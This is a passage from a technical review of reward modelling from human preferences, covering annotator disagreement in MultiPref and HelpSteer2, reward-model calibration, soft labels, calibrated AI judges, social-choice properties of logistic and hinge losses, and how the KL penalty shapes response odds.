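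In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical both times. The team classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures in carrying out the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions depend heavily on the definitions, because the team separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences by content. A changed rating of a routine greeting therefore counts as a non-attitude, whatever the annotator was thinking.

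Ghafouri and colleagues also found that inconsistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is an improvement if those people were merely careless, but they may instead have had moderate views. Somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so people with extreme views tend to score as more consistent, and filtering by consistency could remove moderate ones. The study leaves open whether filtering produces better reward models.

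*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models carelessness by assuming that an annotator either judges a pair properly or picks at random. Companies often check annotators against an expert, but this works badly for preferences because a careful annotator may sincerely disagree with the expert. If people have firm views that split 70 to 30, a careful annotator agrees with a randomly chosen expert 58% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, and it takes about 300 checks to tell them apart reliably.

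Liu and colleagues propose comparing each annotator's answers with that person's own earlier answers instead. In the same example, the careful annotator always repeats the earlier answer, while a guesser repeats six in a row once in 64 attempts on average. This method's advantage shrinks if careful annotators' judgements also vary from day to day.

Random guessing doesn't change which response most people prefer, but a bias that many annotators share can. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may change what annotators reward, perhaps making them favour responses that offer quick, strong emotional support. Suppose 60% of rested annotators prefer a practical answer to a soothing one, but only 30% of exhausted annotators do. If each group casts half the votes, the practical answer gets 45% of the votes and loses. Collecting more votes would only make the 45% estimate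 more precise, and checks on agreement between annotators could miss the problem because the annotators all work under the same conditions.

This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a test but have no results, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, not people who compare chatbot answers.

### What divides annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

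Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in preference data. With help from the creators of two datasets, they released individual annotations that had been public only in combined form.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Annotators in total | 189 | about 1,000 |
| Average pairs per annotator | 225 | 75 |
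| Agreement (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |

MultiPref's annotators either chose the better response and said whether it was slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the team inferred a slight preference from a one-point difference and a significant preference from a larger one. Kappa measures agreement between annotators. It is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

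A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This rule leaves out pairs where annotators leaned slightly in opposite directions, so it probably excludes many cases of near-indifference.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why annotators disagreed, and listed ten causes. Three of them then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. The table gives the share of diverging pairs that involved each cause.

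| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
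| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 160% because annotators can disagree about one pair for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues report that over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

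The coders agreed moderately well. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which counted overlapping sets as partial agreement, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. The samples are small, so the individual percentages are rough. With 50 pairs, 38% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

A bigger problem is that none of the ten causes covers a misclick, a lapse of attention or an annotator with no preference. The "errors" category refers to mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or mind less than others. Two chatbot answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder could attribute a disagreement to length when an annotator had clicked the wrong button. Applying the same coding to pairs on which annotators agreed would show how common these differences are when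 nobody disagrees, but the paper describes no such comparison.

The study therefore makes a good case that style and ambiguity often cause people to disagree, but it doesn't establish how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness. A repeat test like the one Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would give a better estimate.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' predictions reflect these disagreements. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, either on majority labels or on all votes, with each vote as a separate example. On new pairs, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the higher-scoring response. This measures the model's confidence and can't fall below 50%.

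| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Tied | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All test pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

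A pair is "agreed" if nobody preferred the response that the majority rejected, and "tied" if most annotators called it a tie. The MultiPref model trained on all votes was almost equally confident on agreed pairs (66.9%) and diverging pairs (66.3%). It was even more confident when annotators on both sides had significant preferences. The HelpSteer2 models distinguished the groups slightly better.

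The logistic loss should recover preference shares when it has all the votes, and for the average pair it did. Majority labels made the models overconfident, and using every vote largely corrected this. The MultiPref model trained on all votes had an average confidence of 64.7% and agreed with 64.8% of individual labels. With majority labels, its average confidence was 76.2% and its agreement 66.3%. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where confidence was 68.8% and agreement 67.8% with all votes, against 72.5% and 68.3% with majority labels.

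The models still couldn't distinguish agreed pairs from divided ones, and the loss doesn't guarantee that they will. Minimizing the loss recovers the vote share for a pair whose votes are in the training data, if the model can freely adjust the gap between its two reward scores. For a new pair, the model has only the text, and the loss is lowest when the model predicts the average share among all the pairs it can't distinguish. Suppose people unanimously prefer the longer answer in half of these pairs and split evenly in the other half. If nothing in the text shows which half a pair belongs to, the best prediction for every pair is that 75% of people prefer the longer answer, which is calibrated but doesn't identify the divisive pairs.

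Small panels also make the labels "agreed" and "diverging" less reliable. If 70% of people prefer A, four annotators will be unanimous about 25% of the time. If 90% prefer A, four annotators will disagree 34% of the time. Even a model that predicted every true preference share correctly would therefore give some "agreed" pairs a modest probability and some "diverging" pairs a high one.

Another reason may be that the score gap partly reflects how different the two responses are. Similar responses tend to produce ties, and the models gave tied pairs the smallest gaps. Divisive pairs often differ in an obvious way, such as when one response refuses and the other answers in full. To predict an even split, the model would have to learn that people's reactions to that difference cancel out.

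Zhang and colleagues describe the models as too decisive about divided pairs, which is right for the MultiPref model trained on majority labels. When four annotators disagree and none chooses a tie, at most 75% of their votes can go to one response, but this model's average confidence on such pairs was 79.8%. The model trained on all votes had a plausible average confidence of 66.3% on divided pairs, but its 66.9% is far too low for pairs on which everyone with a preference chose the same response.

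### Finding the divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on this with reward models that predict a distribution for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, like the Gaussian rewards described earlier, but also uses ties and the strength of each preference. It counts a reward difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. These fixed thresholds set the scale of the rewards, which plain votes can't do. Training fits the predicted mix of labels to the recorded mix.

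A classifier trained on HelpSteer2 predicts how annotators' ratings of a response will be spread from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if ratings of 1 and 5 are both likely.

The evaluation metric was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For a model that gives each response a single score, a small gap between the two scores counted as the sign of disagreement.

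| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

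The paper reports an AUROC improvement of 0.16 over standard reward models, from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, the rating classifier gains as much, but the mean-and-variance model gains only about 0.09. The Bradley-Terry scores below 0.5 mean that divisive pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than the others.

An AUROC of 0.615 is an improvement, but a developer couldn't rely on it to find divisive pairs. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from predicting a variance. The version trained only on which response won did much worse than the one trained on graded labels, so the extra information in the labels matters. A fairer comparison would give the same graded labels to a model that predicts a single score, for example through ordinal regression.

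### Soft labels, calibration and better answers

Training on soft labels is equivalent to training on each vote separately under the logistic loss, so soft labels can't remove the difficulty of predicting disagreement on new text. Khurana and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on about 42,000 posts labelled for hate speech, with one to five annotators per post. Soft labels made the model's probabilities slightly more accurate but barely changed how well it classified posts. The model remained highly confident on many posts that annotators disagreed about.

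Part of the problem may be how the team built the labels. Their exponential formula converts a 3-to-0 vote into a probability of 95% and a 2-to-1 vote into 73%. A single unopposed vote also becomes 73%, so one person's opinion and a divided panel get the same label. Khurana and colleagues themselves conclude that three to five annotators are too few for a model to learn how a crowd would split.

Better estimates of preference shares don't necessarily lead to better answers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares ordinary DPO with two ways of using a soft label p. Conservative DPO uses p as the target, so it fits the preference share. The paper's own method, GDPO, multiplies the gap by 2p − 1 before applying the logistic loss:

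log(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)z)).

At a gap of zero, the conservative DPO and GDPO losses both have a slope of 0.5 − p, so a 70% label gives each the same initial push of 0.2. Conservative DPO stops widening the gap at 0.85, but GDPO keeps widening it because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. GDPO therefore uses disagreement only to weight each pair, and the trained gap doesn't recover the share of annotators who preferred a response. An evenly split pair has no effect on GDPO training.

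The experiments fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 using soft labels from a larger version. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the larger model. Anthropic Helpful consists of conversations, and Plasma Plan of plans for everyday activities. The last column uses a version of Plasma Plan without labels of 80% or more.

| Method | Anthropic Helpful | Plasma Plan | Plasma Plan, no confident labels |
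|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, binary labels | 86.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Conservative DPO, soft labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| GDPO, soft labels | 88.9% | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| IPO, binary labels | 91.1% | 56.2% | 47.6% |

Conservative DPO was, on average, the best of the three DPO methods at predicting which of two plans the AI labeller would prefer, but it produced the least successful answers. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing answers. The models always wrote the text they assigned the highest probability, and that text may be wrong even when a model accurately reproduces a spread of preferences.

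The test also favours methods that pick one preferred answer. The same AI model supplied the labels and judged the answers, and a win rate doesn't measure how well a method represents the 30% who would have preferred something else. The results support GDPO for developers who want to please a single judge, but they don't show how any of these methods would serve people who disagree.

### Automated judges

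Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare responses, and these judges can also hide disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested one that could declare a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%.

This can penalise models that are cautious by design. The team used their rating classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and each time WildBench's judge preferred the response that complied.

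Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to predict what share of a population would prefer each response. They gave one set of judges 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and trained them to write the average vote as a probability. Another set got 50,000 prompts with one vote each and learned by reinforcement. If a judge predicts p and the vote is y, either 0 or 1, its reward is

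1 − (p − y)².

The expected reward is highest when p equals the real preference share, so single votes are enough in principle. The team also tried a logarithmic reward, which has the same property but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

The table compares these judges with two simpler methods. "Share error" is the average squared difference between the predicted share and the recorded one. "Calibration error" is the gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of predictions made with similar confidence. Lower is better for both.

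| Method | Gemma 9B: share error | Gemma 9B: calibration error | Qwen 7B: share error | Qwen 7B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Training on ten-vote averages | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Single votes, squared reward | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| Single votes, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

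Single votes with the squared reward gave the smallest share error on both models. Li and colleagues infer that labelling many prompts once uses a fixed budget better than labelling fewer prompts ten times. That may be true, but the two sets of judges were also trained with different algorithms, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the votes over more prompts.

Temperature scaling is a simple method that divides all of a judge's internal scores by one number, chosen on separate data, before converting them to probabilities. On Gemma, it had the lowest calibration error in the table. But it can't change which response the judge scores higher, and the scaled judge agreed with the majority on 80.7% of pairs, compared with 87.1% for the judge trained on single votes with the squared reward.

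Even that judge's estimates were often far from the recorded share. A squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, and chance variation in ten votes explains at most a third of the squared error. A judge can therefore be fairly well calibrated across a dataset and still give a poor estimate of how divided people are on a particular pair.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, produced the votes in this experiment. A single model's simulated disagreements may be easier to predict than disagreements among people. The trained Gemma judge agreed with 73.2% of human majority labels on PandaLM, a test set with three annotators per pair, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. That test measures only whether the judge picks the majority's choice, not whether it predicts human preference shares.

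### What is missing for the hinge loss

None of these experiments trained a reward model or a judge with the hinge loss. The closest method is IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed gap on every pair. In the PaLM 2 experiments, IPO beat DPO on Anthropic Helpful but did far worse on Plasma Plan, so the results don't consistently favor either method.

A hinge-trained model would probably be worse calibrated than the MultiPref model trained on all votes, because the hinge loss is lowest at the same score gap whether an answer gets 65% or 95% of the votes. A developer could convert hinge scores into probabilities afterwards by fitting a curve to new votes, much as temperature scaling does. This could correct the average confidence, but it couldn't assign different probabilities to pairs with the same gap.

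In practice, the hinge loss might do little worse than the logistic loss on divided pairs, because the logistic models in Zhang and colleagues' test barely distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones. To test this, researchers could train models with each loss on the same MultiPref votes and compare their reward gaps on agreed, tied and diverging pairs. A good test would also need far more than four votes on each test pair, and would need to ask the same people some questions more than once.

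## How a single score settles conflicts of values

Even a reward model that predicted every preference share correctly would have to put responses in a single order, including responses that people rank differently because their values differ. Elections also have to combine conflicting rankings into one, and social choice theory studies the rules for doing so. A loss function acts as such a rule when a model is trained with it on many people's comparisons. Under certain conditions, the logistic loss gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. The hinge loss follows the majority when it is fitted to a single pair, but not always when it is fitted to several pairs that have responses in common.

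### Points, majorities and unanimity

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1784, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. If people vote on the options two at a time, an option's Borda count is the number of votes it wins.

Pairwise majority compares options two at a time and picks the one more people prefer. An option that beats every other option in these comparisons is the Condorcet winner. A rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency if it produces the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists. If the majorities form a cycle, no such ranking exists and the requirement doesn't apply.

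Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement: if everyone prefers A to B, the rule must rank A above B. The Borda count can fail the majority test, but it always meets this requirement when everyone ranks every option. Anyone who ranks B above C also ranks A above C, so A gets every point that B gets, plus one from each voter for beating B.

### Why the Bradley-Terry fit counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count. The proof is short. The slope of the logistic loss on one pair is the predicted preference share minus the real one. At the best fit, these differences must cancel out for each option a, so

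Σ 1/(1+exp(−(s_a − s_c))) = Σ p(a,c),

where both sums run over every other option c, s is an option's score, and p(a,c) is the share of people who prefer a to c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's Borda count, as an average per voter. An option with a higher score always has more predicted wins, because the model expects it to do better against every third option and to win the direct comparison. The option with more real wins must therefore have the higher score.

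The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. It still holds with a penalty on the squares of the scores, which keeps them finite. Preference datasets don't meet these conditions, since a typical response appears in only one comparison, so the theorem is a better guide to how a model ranks broad kinds of response than to how it ranks individual ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that the theorem may explain why some chatbots seem to give "the safe average", because the Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable.

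### Red, green and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count and the majority disagree. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count with 7 pairwise votes, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although three of the five people rank blue first.

If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the logistic loss is lowest with scores of 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

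| Pair | Real share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The two predicted shares add up to 1.40 for red and 1.20 for blue. The real shares have the same totals, which confirms the fit. Red comes first even though three of the five people rank blue above everything else. If nobody had voted on green, the logistic loss would have put blue ahead of red by 0.41.

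Under the hinge loss with a margin of 1, red and blue each score 1 and green scores 0, for a total penalty of 9 over the 15 votes. Raising blue's score by a small amount x would reduce the penalty on the red and blue pair by x, because three votes favour blue and two favour red. But it would add 2x on the blue and green pair, because the three votes for blue already meet the margin and the penalty on each of the two votes for green grows by x. Following the majority's order, with blue at 2, red at 1 and green still at 0, gives a total penalty of 10.

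Blue's single score affects two pairs, so the hinge loss produces a tie here instead of following the majority. It can also reverse the majority's preference. Suppose the survey offers three shades of green, which everyone ranks in the same order, with red just above them. The hinge loss is then lowest with red at 3, blue at 2 and the greens at 2, 1 and 0, which puts red above blue.

The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. With one shade of green, blue ranks first under both losses when the data compare red with blue more than twice as often as any other pair.

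### Helpful against harmless

A single score may also have to settle a conflict between two aims. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt often indicates which aim applies, because most prompts in the harmlessness part try to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite aim.

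They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
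| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs, although half its training labels were about avoiding harm. This fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, since most ways of pooling the two aims would give a result in between. A version that predicted a distribution of scores for each response, and judged the response by a very low percentile, preferred the harmful one in 13.4% of the pairs, with an accuracy of 66.2%.

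### A score that contradicts everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that a model's scores can take any values. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose scores are more limited, because each response's score is a weighted sum of its features. The paper assumes that each person ranks all the responses and that, for each person, some weighted sum reproduces that ranking.

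Write the loss as ℓ(x), where x is the rejected response's score minus the preferred one's. Their theorem says that minimising the loss fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency if

- the loss can fall below its value at x = 0, and
- it is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex, meaning that its curve has no straight stretches.

The theorem covers both standard losses. Each is lower when the preferred response is ahead than when the two responses tie. The logistic loss is strictly convex. The hinge loss is convex and never decreases, though it isn't strictly convex because it consists of two straight lines. The theorem excludes a hinge without a margin, max(0, x), only because giving every response the same score minimises it. "Fails" here means that some set of responses and voters produces the wrong ranking, not that every set does. *Axiom Satisfiability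 of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies an incorrect weight vector in the published proof but says that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

An example with four responses is enough to show the problem. Four out of five people care only about accuracy, and the fifth cares only about brevity. The table shows both features relative to response Z, assuming every pair is compared equally often.

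| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Logistic score | Hinge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 | −40 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| X | 10 | −20 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y is more accurate and briefer than Z, so all five people prefer it, yet the model scores it lower under both losses. The more accurate of the disputed responses are also longer, so the model can fit most of the votes by rewarding length. The logistic fit puts a weight of −0.042 on brevity and only 0.003 on accuracy. Length fits the votes better than accuracy does because the best score for W is about twice the best score for X, and W is twice as far from Z as X is in length but four times as far in accuracy. The comparison of Y with Z counts against rewarding length, but those two responses are so similar that it has little influence on the fit.

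An error of 0.04 would hardly matter in reinforcement learning. The logistic weights cause more harm when they score new responses. For example, a response with an accuracy of 11 and a brevity of 0 would suit all five people better than X, but the weights would score it more than 0.8 below X.

Majority labels would fix this example, because a score based on accuracy alone satisfies every majority. Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels gives pairwise majority consistency for nearly any loss that never decreases, as long as a weighted sum can produce the majority's ranking. They also prove that any rule that chooses a weighted sum using only majority labels will violate a unanimous preference in some case, because those labels don't show which preferences are unanimous.

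Ge and colleagues' own rule passes both tests. It ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, as far as a weighted sum allows, and never reverses a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues return to hard constraints, but apply them to the majority's choice on each pair instead of to every vote. Their method requires a minimum score gap for each majority or unanimous preference. If a weighted sum can't provide that gap, the method adds a separate correction to some responses' scores, keeping the total correction as small as possible. If the majorities form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle.

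These corrections don't exist for new responses, so developers can use only the weighted sum. A second version of the method penalises the weighted sum for each constraint it violates. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version violated 16% fewer majority and unanimous preferences than Bradley-Terry training.

### Richer models and more even data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that models more flexible than a weighted sum can have the same problem at any fixed model size. Scores that are polynomials of the features can fail both tests, whatever limit the developer sets on their degree. Neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably limited weights can contradict a unanimous preference. Both proofs require a strictly convex loss, so they cover the logistic loss but not the hinge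 loss. For the hinge loss, the relevant result is still Ge and colleagues' theorem on weighted sums.

The counterexamples need more responses as the model gets larger. For polynomials of degree 10, the construction uses 112 carefully placed responses. A model large enough to score every response in a given dataset freely would avoid the failure on that dataset, at least under the logistic loss with evenly compared pairs, because its ranking would match the Borda count, which never reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their impossibility results extend to transformers with a fixed architecture, the type of network behind current language models.

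*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other comes from majority preferences that no set of scores can fit. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it separates responses whose majority preferences form cycles. In the paper's experiments, the total was often lowest for a medium-sized representation. But a richer representation that keeps all the old information can't raise the lowest achievable loss, since the model could still produce its old scores. Any increase in the total from such a representation must come from how the model is trained or from limits on the scores it can give.

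Hollender and Kraiczy also tried changing the data. In their model, each comparison is an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, a weighted sum never contradicts a unanimous preference, provided at least two voters differ. The theorem assumes a differentiable loss, and the hinge loss isn't differentiable at the margin. But the proof uses the slope only at a gap of zero, where the hinge loss is smooth, so the result should hold for the hinge loss too.

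Bradley-Terry training can also fail when the arrows cover all directions evenly but vary in length. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, the disputed arrows are 22 to 57 points long and point roughly the same way, whereas the arrow from Z to Y is 1.4 points long. Developers can make the arrows equally long by rescaling each difference. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons.

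Evenly distributed data still don't guarantee pairwise majority consistency for strictly convex losses. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a flaw. If 51% of people care only about accuracy and 49% only about brevity, pairwise majority consistency requires a score based on accuracy alone, but if 2% of people switch to brevity, it requires one based on brevity alone. In many applications, a score that mixes the two seems more sensible.

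### When one person labels each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails nearly all of these tests. Part of the answer, as Dong and colleagues summarise it, is that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner if a single person labels each comparison.

At least part of the reason is that when a pair has only one vote, that vote is the majority. A flexible model can fit all such votes unless they form a cycle. A model that fits them all agrees with the majority of votes in the dataset, which may differ from the majority of people.

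In the colour example, suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs. Red always beats green. Blue beats both other colours with probability 0.6 × 0.6, so the labels match the population's majority ranking only 36% of the time. Red comes first 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. If the reward model learns from thousands of similar triples instead, it pools the votes, and the Borda count applies again.

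### How much a ranking can cost

Neither the Borda count nor majority rule takes account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options:

- 60% of people value A at 10, and the others value it at 0.
- 90% value B at 3. The remaining 10%, who all value A at 0, value B at 1.
- Everyone values C at 2.

A has the highest average value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It also beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But B beats C by 90% to 10%, which gives B the highest Borda count. The Bradley-Terry fit, which uses the logistic loss, therefore ranks B first, unlike both the majority and the average. The hinge loss gives A and B the same score.

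Economists and computer scientists measure such losses by dividing the best option's average value by the chosen option's. In this example, choosing B gives a ratio of 2.1. The largest ratio consistent with the votes is called the distortion. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea for elections in 2006. Hollender and Kraiczy note that Gölz and colleagues extended it to distributions of preferences in 2025, when studying whether preference training optimises for what people prefer.

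Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value the grant information at 0 and other content at 1, while 20% value the grant information at 100 and other content at 0. The grant information is then worth 20 on average and the other content 0.8, so if the chatbot leaves out the grant information, it omits content worth 25 times as much as what it shows. If each student always votes for the content they value more, the votes would be the same even if the 20% valued the grant information at 1,000, so this ratio has no upper limit.

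Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the logistic loss ranks options by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and equally spread for each one. Ordinary variation in judgement may come close to meeting these conditions, but a conflict of values doesn't, because opinions vary much more about some responses than others.

### Which rule is fairer to minorities?

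The Borda count and majority rule can give different results only when there are at least three options. With two, the low-income students lose under either rule, as does anyone outvoted on a yes-or-no question.

The best argument for the Borda count is that it reflects what the losing side would accept. In the colour example, majority rule picks blue, which is the last choice of two people. The Borda count picks red, which is nobody's last choice and is the second choice of the three who prefer blue. The count also gives everyone the same influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it is equivalent to replacing each person's value for an option with the option's position in that person's ranking, then averaging. This gives too little weight to students who badly need the grant information, but it stops a small group from deciding the outcome by holding extreme views. The researchers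 warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

Defenders of majority rule have a strong reply, because it can protect compromises too, and adding more options can't change the result of a contest between two existing ones. Suppose people rank three responses to a question about physical discipline of pets. One rejects it, one lists acceptable forms, and the third explains both views. The first two are each the top choice of 45% of people, all of whom rank the balanced response second, and the remaining 10% rank the balanced response first. The balanced response then beats each rival by 55% to 45%, and it also has the highest Borda count.

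Now suppose the dataset contains two versions of the list, and everyone finds one version slightly better. The 10% who favour the balanced response divide equally over whether rejection or the lists come next. The balanced response still beats every rival by 55% to 45%, for an average of 1.65 wins per voter. But the better list has 1.95, because it beats its near-copy every time. The Borda count now picks the better list, and the 45% who reject all physical discipline get an answer they object to. (The hinge loss gives the better list and the balanced response equal scores.)

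This danger is realistic because a language model writes the responses that people compare and may produce many versions of one view. The Borda count also rewards insincere votes. In the colour example, if two of the three people who favour blue falsely ranked green above red, red would fall to 5 wins and blue would come first with 6.

The argument for the Borda count therefore depends on a balanced set of options, which developers rarely check for. If they can't ensure this, majority rule is probably safer for minorities whenever the options include a real compromise. To follow majority rule, developers can use Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to do well in head-to-head comparisons without first fitting scores. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that this method finds the Condorcet winner when the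 majorities contain no cycle, whereas RLHF can miss it.

When no compromise is available, neither rule gives the minority anything. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule meant to reflect the sizes of groups in the population, and shows that the rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency only at one extreme setting. All these rules also depend on who votes, so a minority with no members among the annotators has no votes under any of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that labels pooled from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't express society's preferences.

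## Whether disagreement survives the training of the model

A ranking of responses doesn't determine how often a chatbot should write each one. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a model could write A every time or seven times in ten, and both would be consistent with the ranking. How often the trained model writes each response depends on the gap between their scores and on β, the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near the reference model. At commonly used values of β, a model trained on a 7 to 3 vote almost never writes B, whichever loss produced the scores.

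### What the penalty does to the odds

Reinforcement learning maximises the average score minus β times a distance from the reference model. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model writes A with probability q₀, and the trained model writes it with probability q. If B's score is zero and A's is z, the quantity to maximise is

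qz − β[q·log(q/q₀) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−q₀))].

Its slope in q is z − β[log(q/(1−q)) − log(q₀/(1−q₀))], which is zero when

q/(1−q) = q₀/(1−q₀) × exp(z/β).

The trained model's odds are therefore the starting odds times exp(z/β). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from this relation.

The table shows the odds of writing A instead of B at each loss's best gap, which is log(p/(1−p)) for the logistic loss and 1 for the hinge loss. These odds assume that the reference model is equally likely to write either.

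| Share preferring A | Logistic, β = 1 | Hinge, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.1 | Hinge, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
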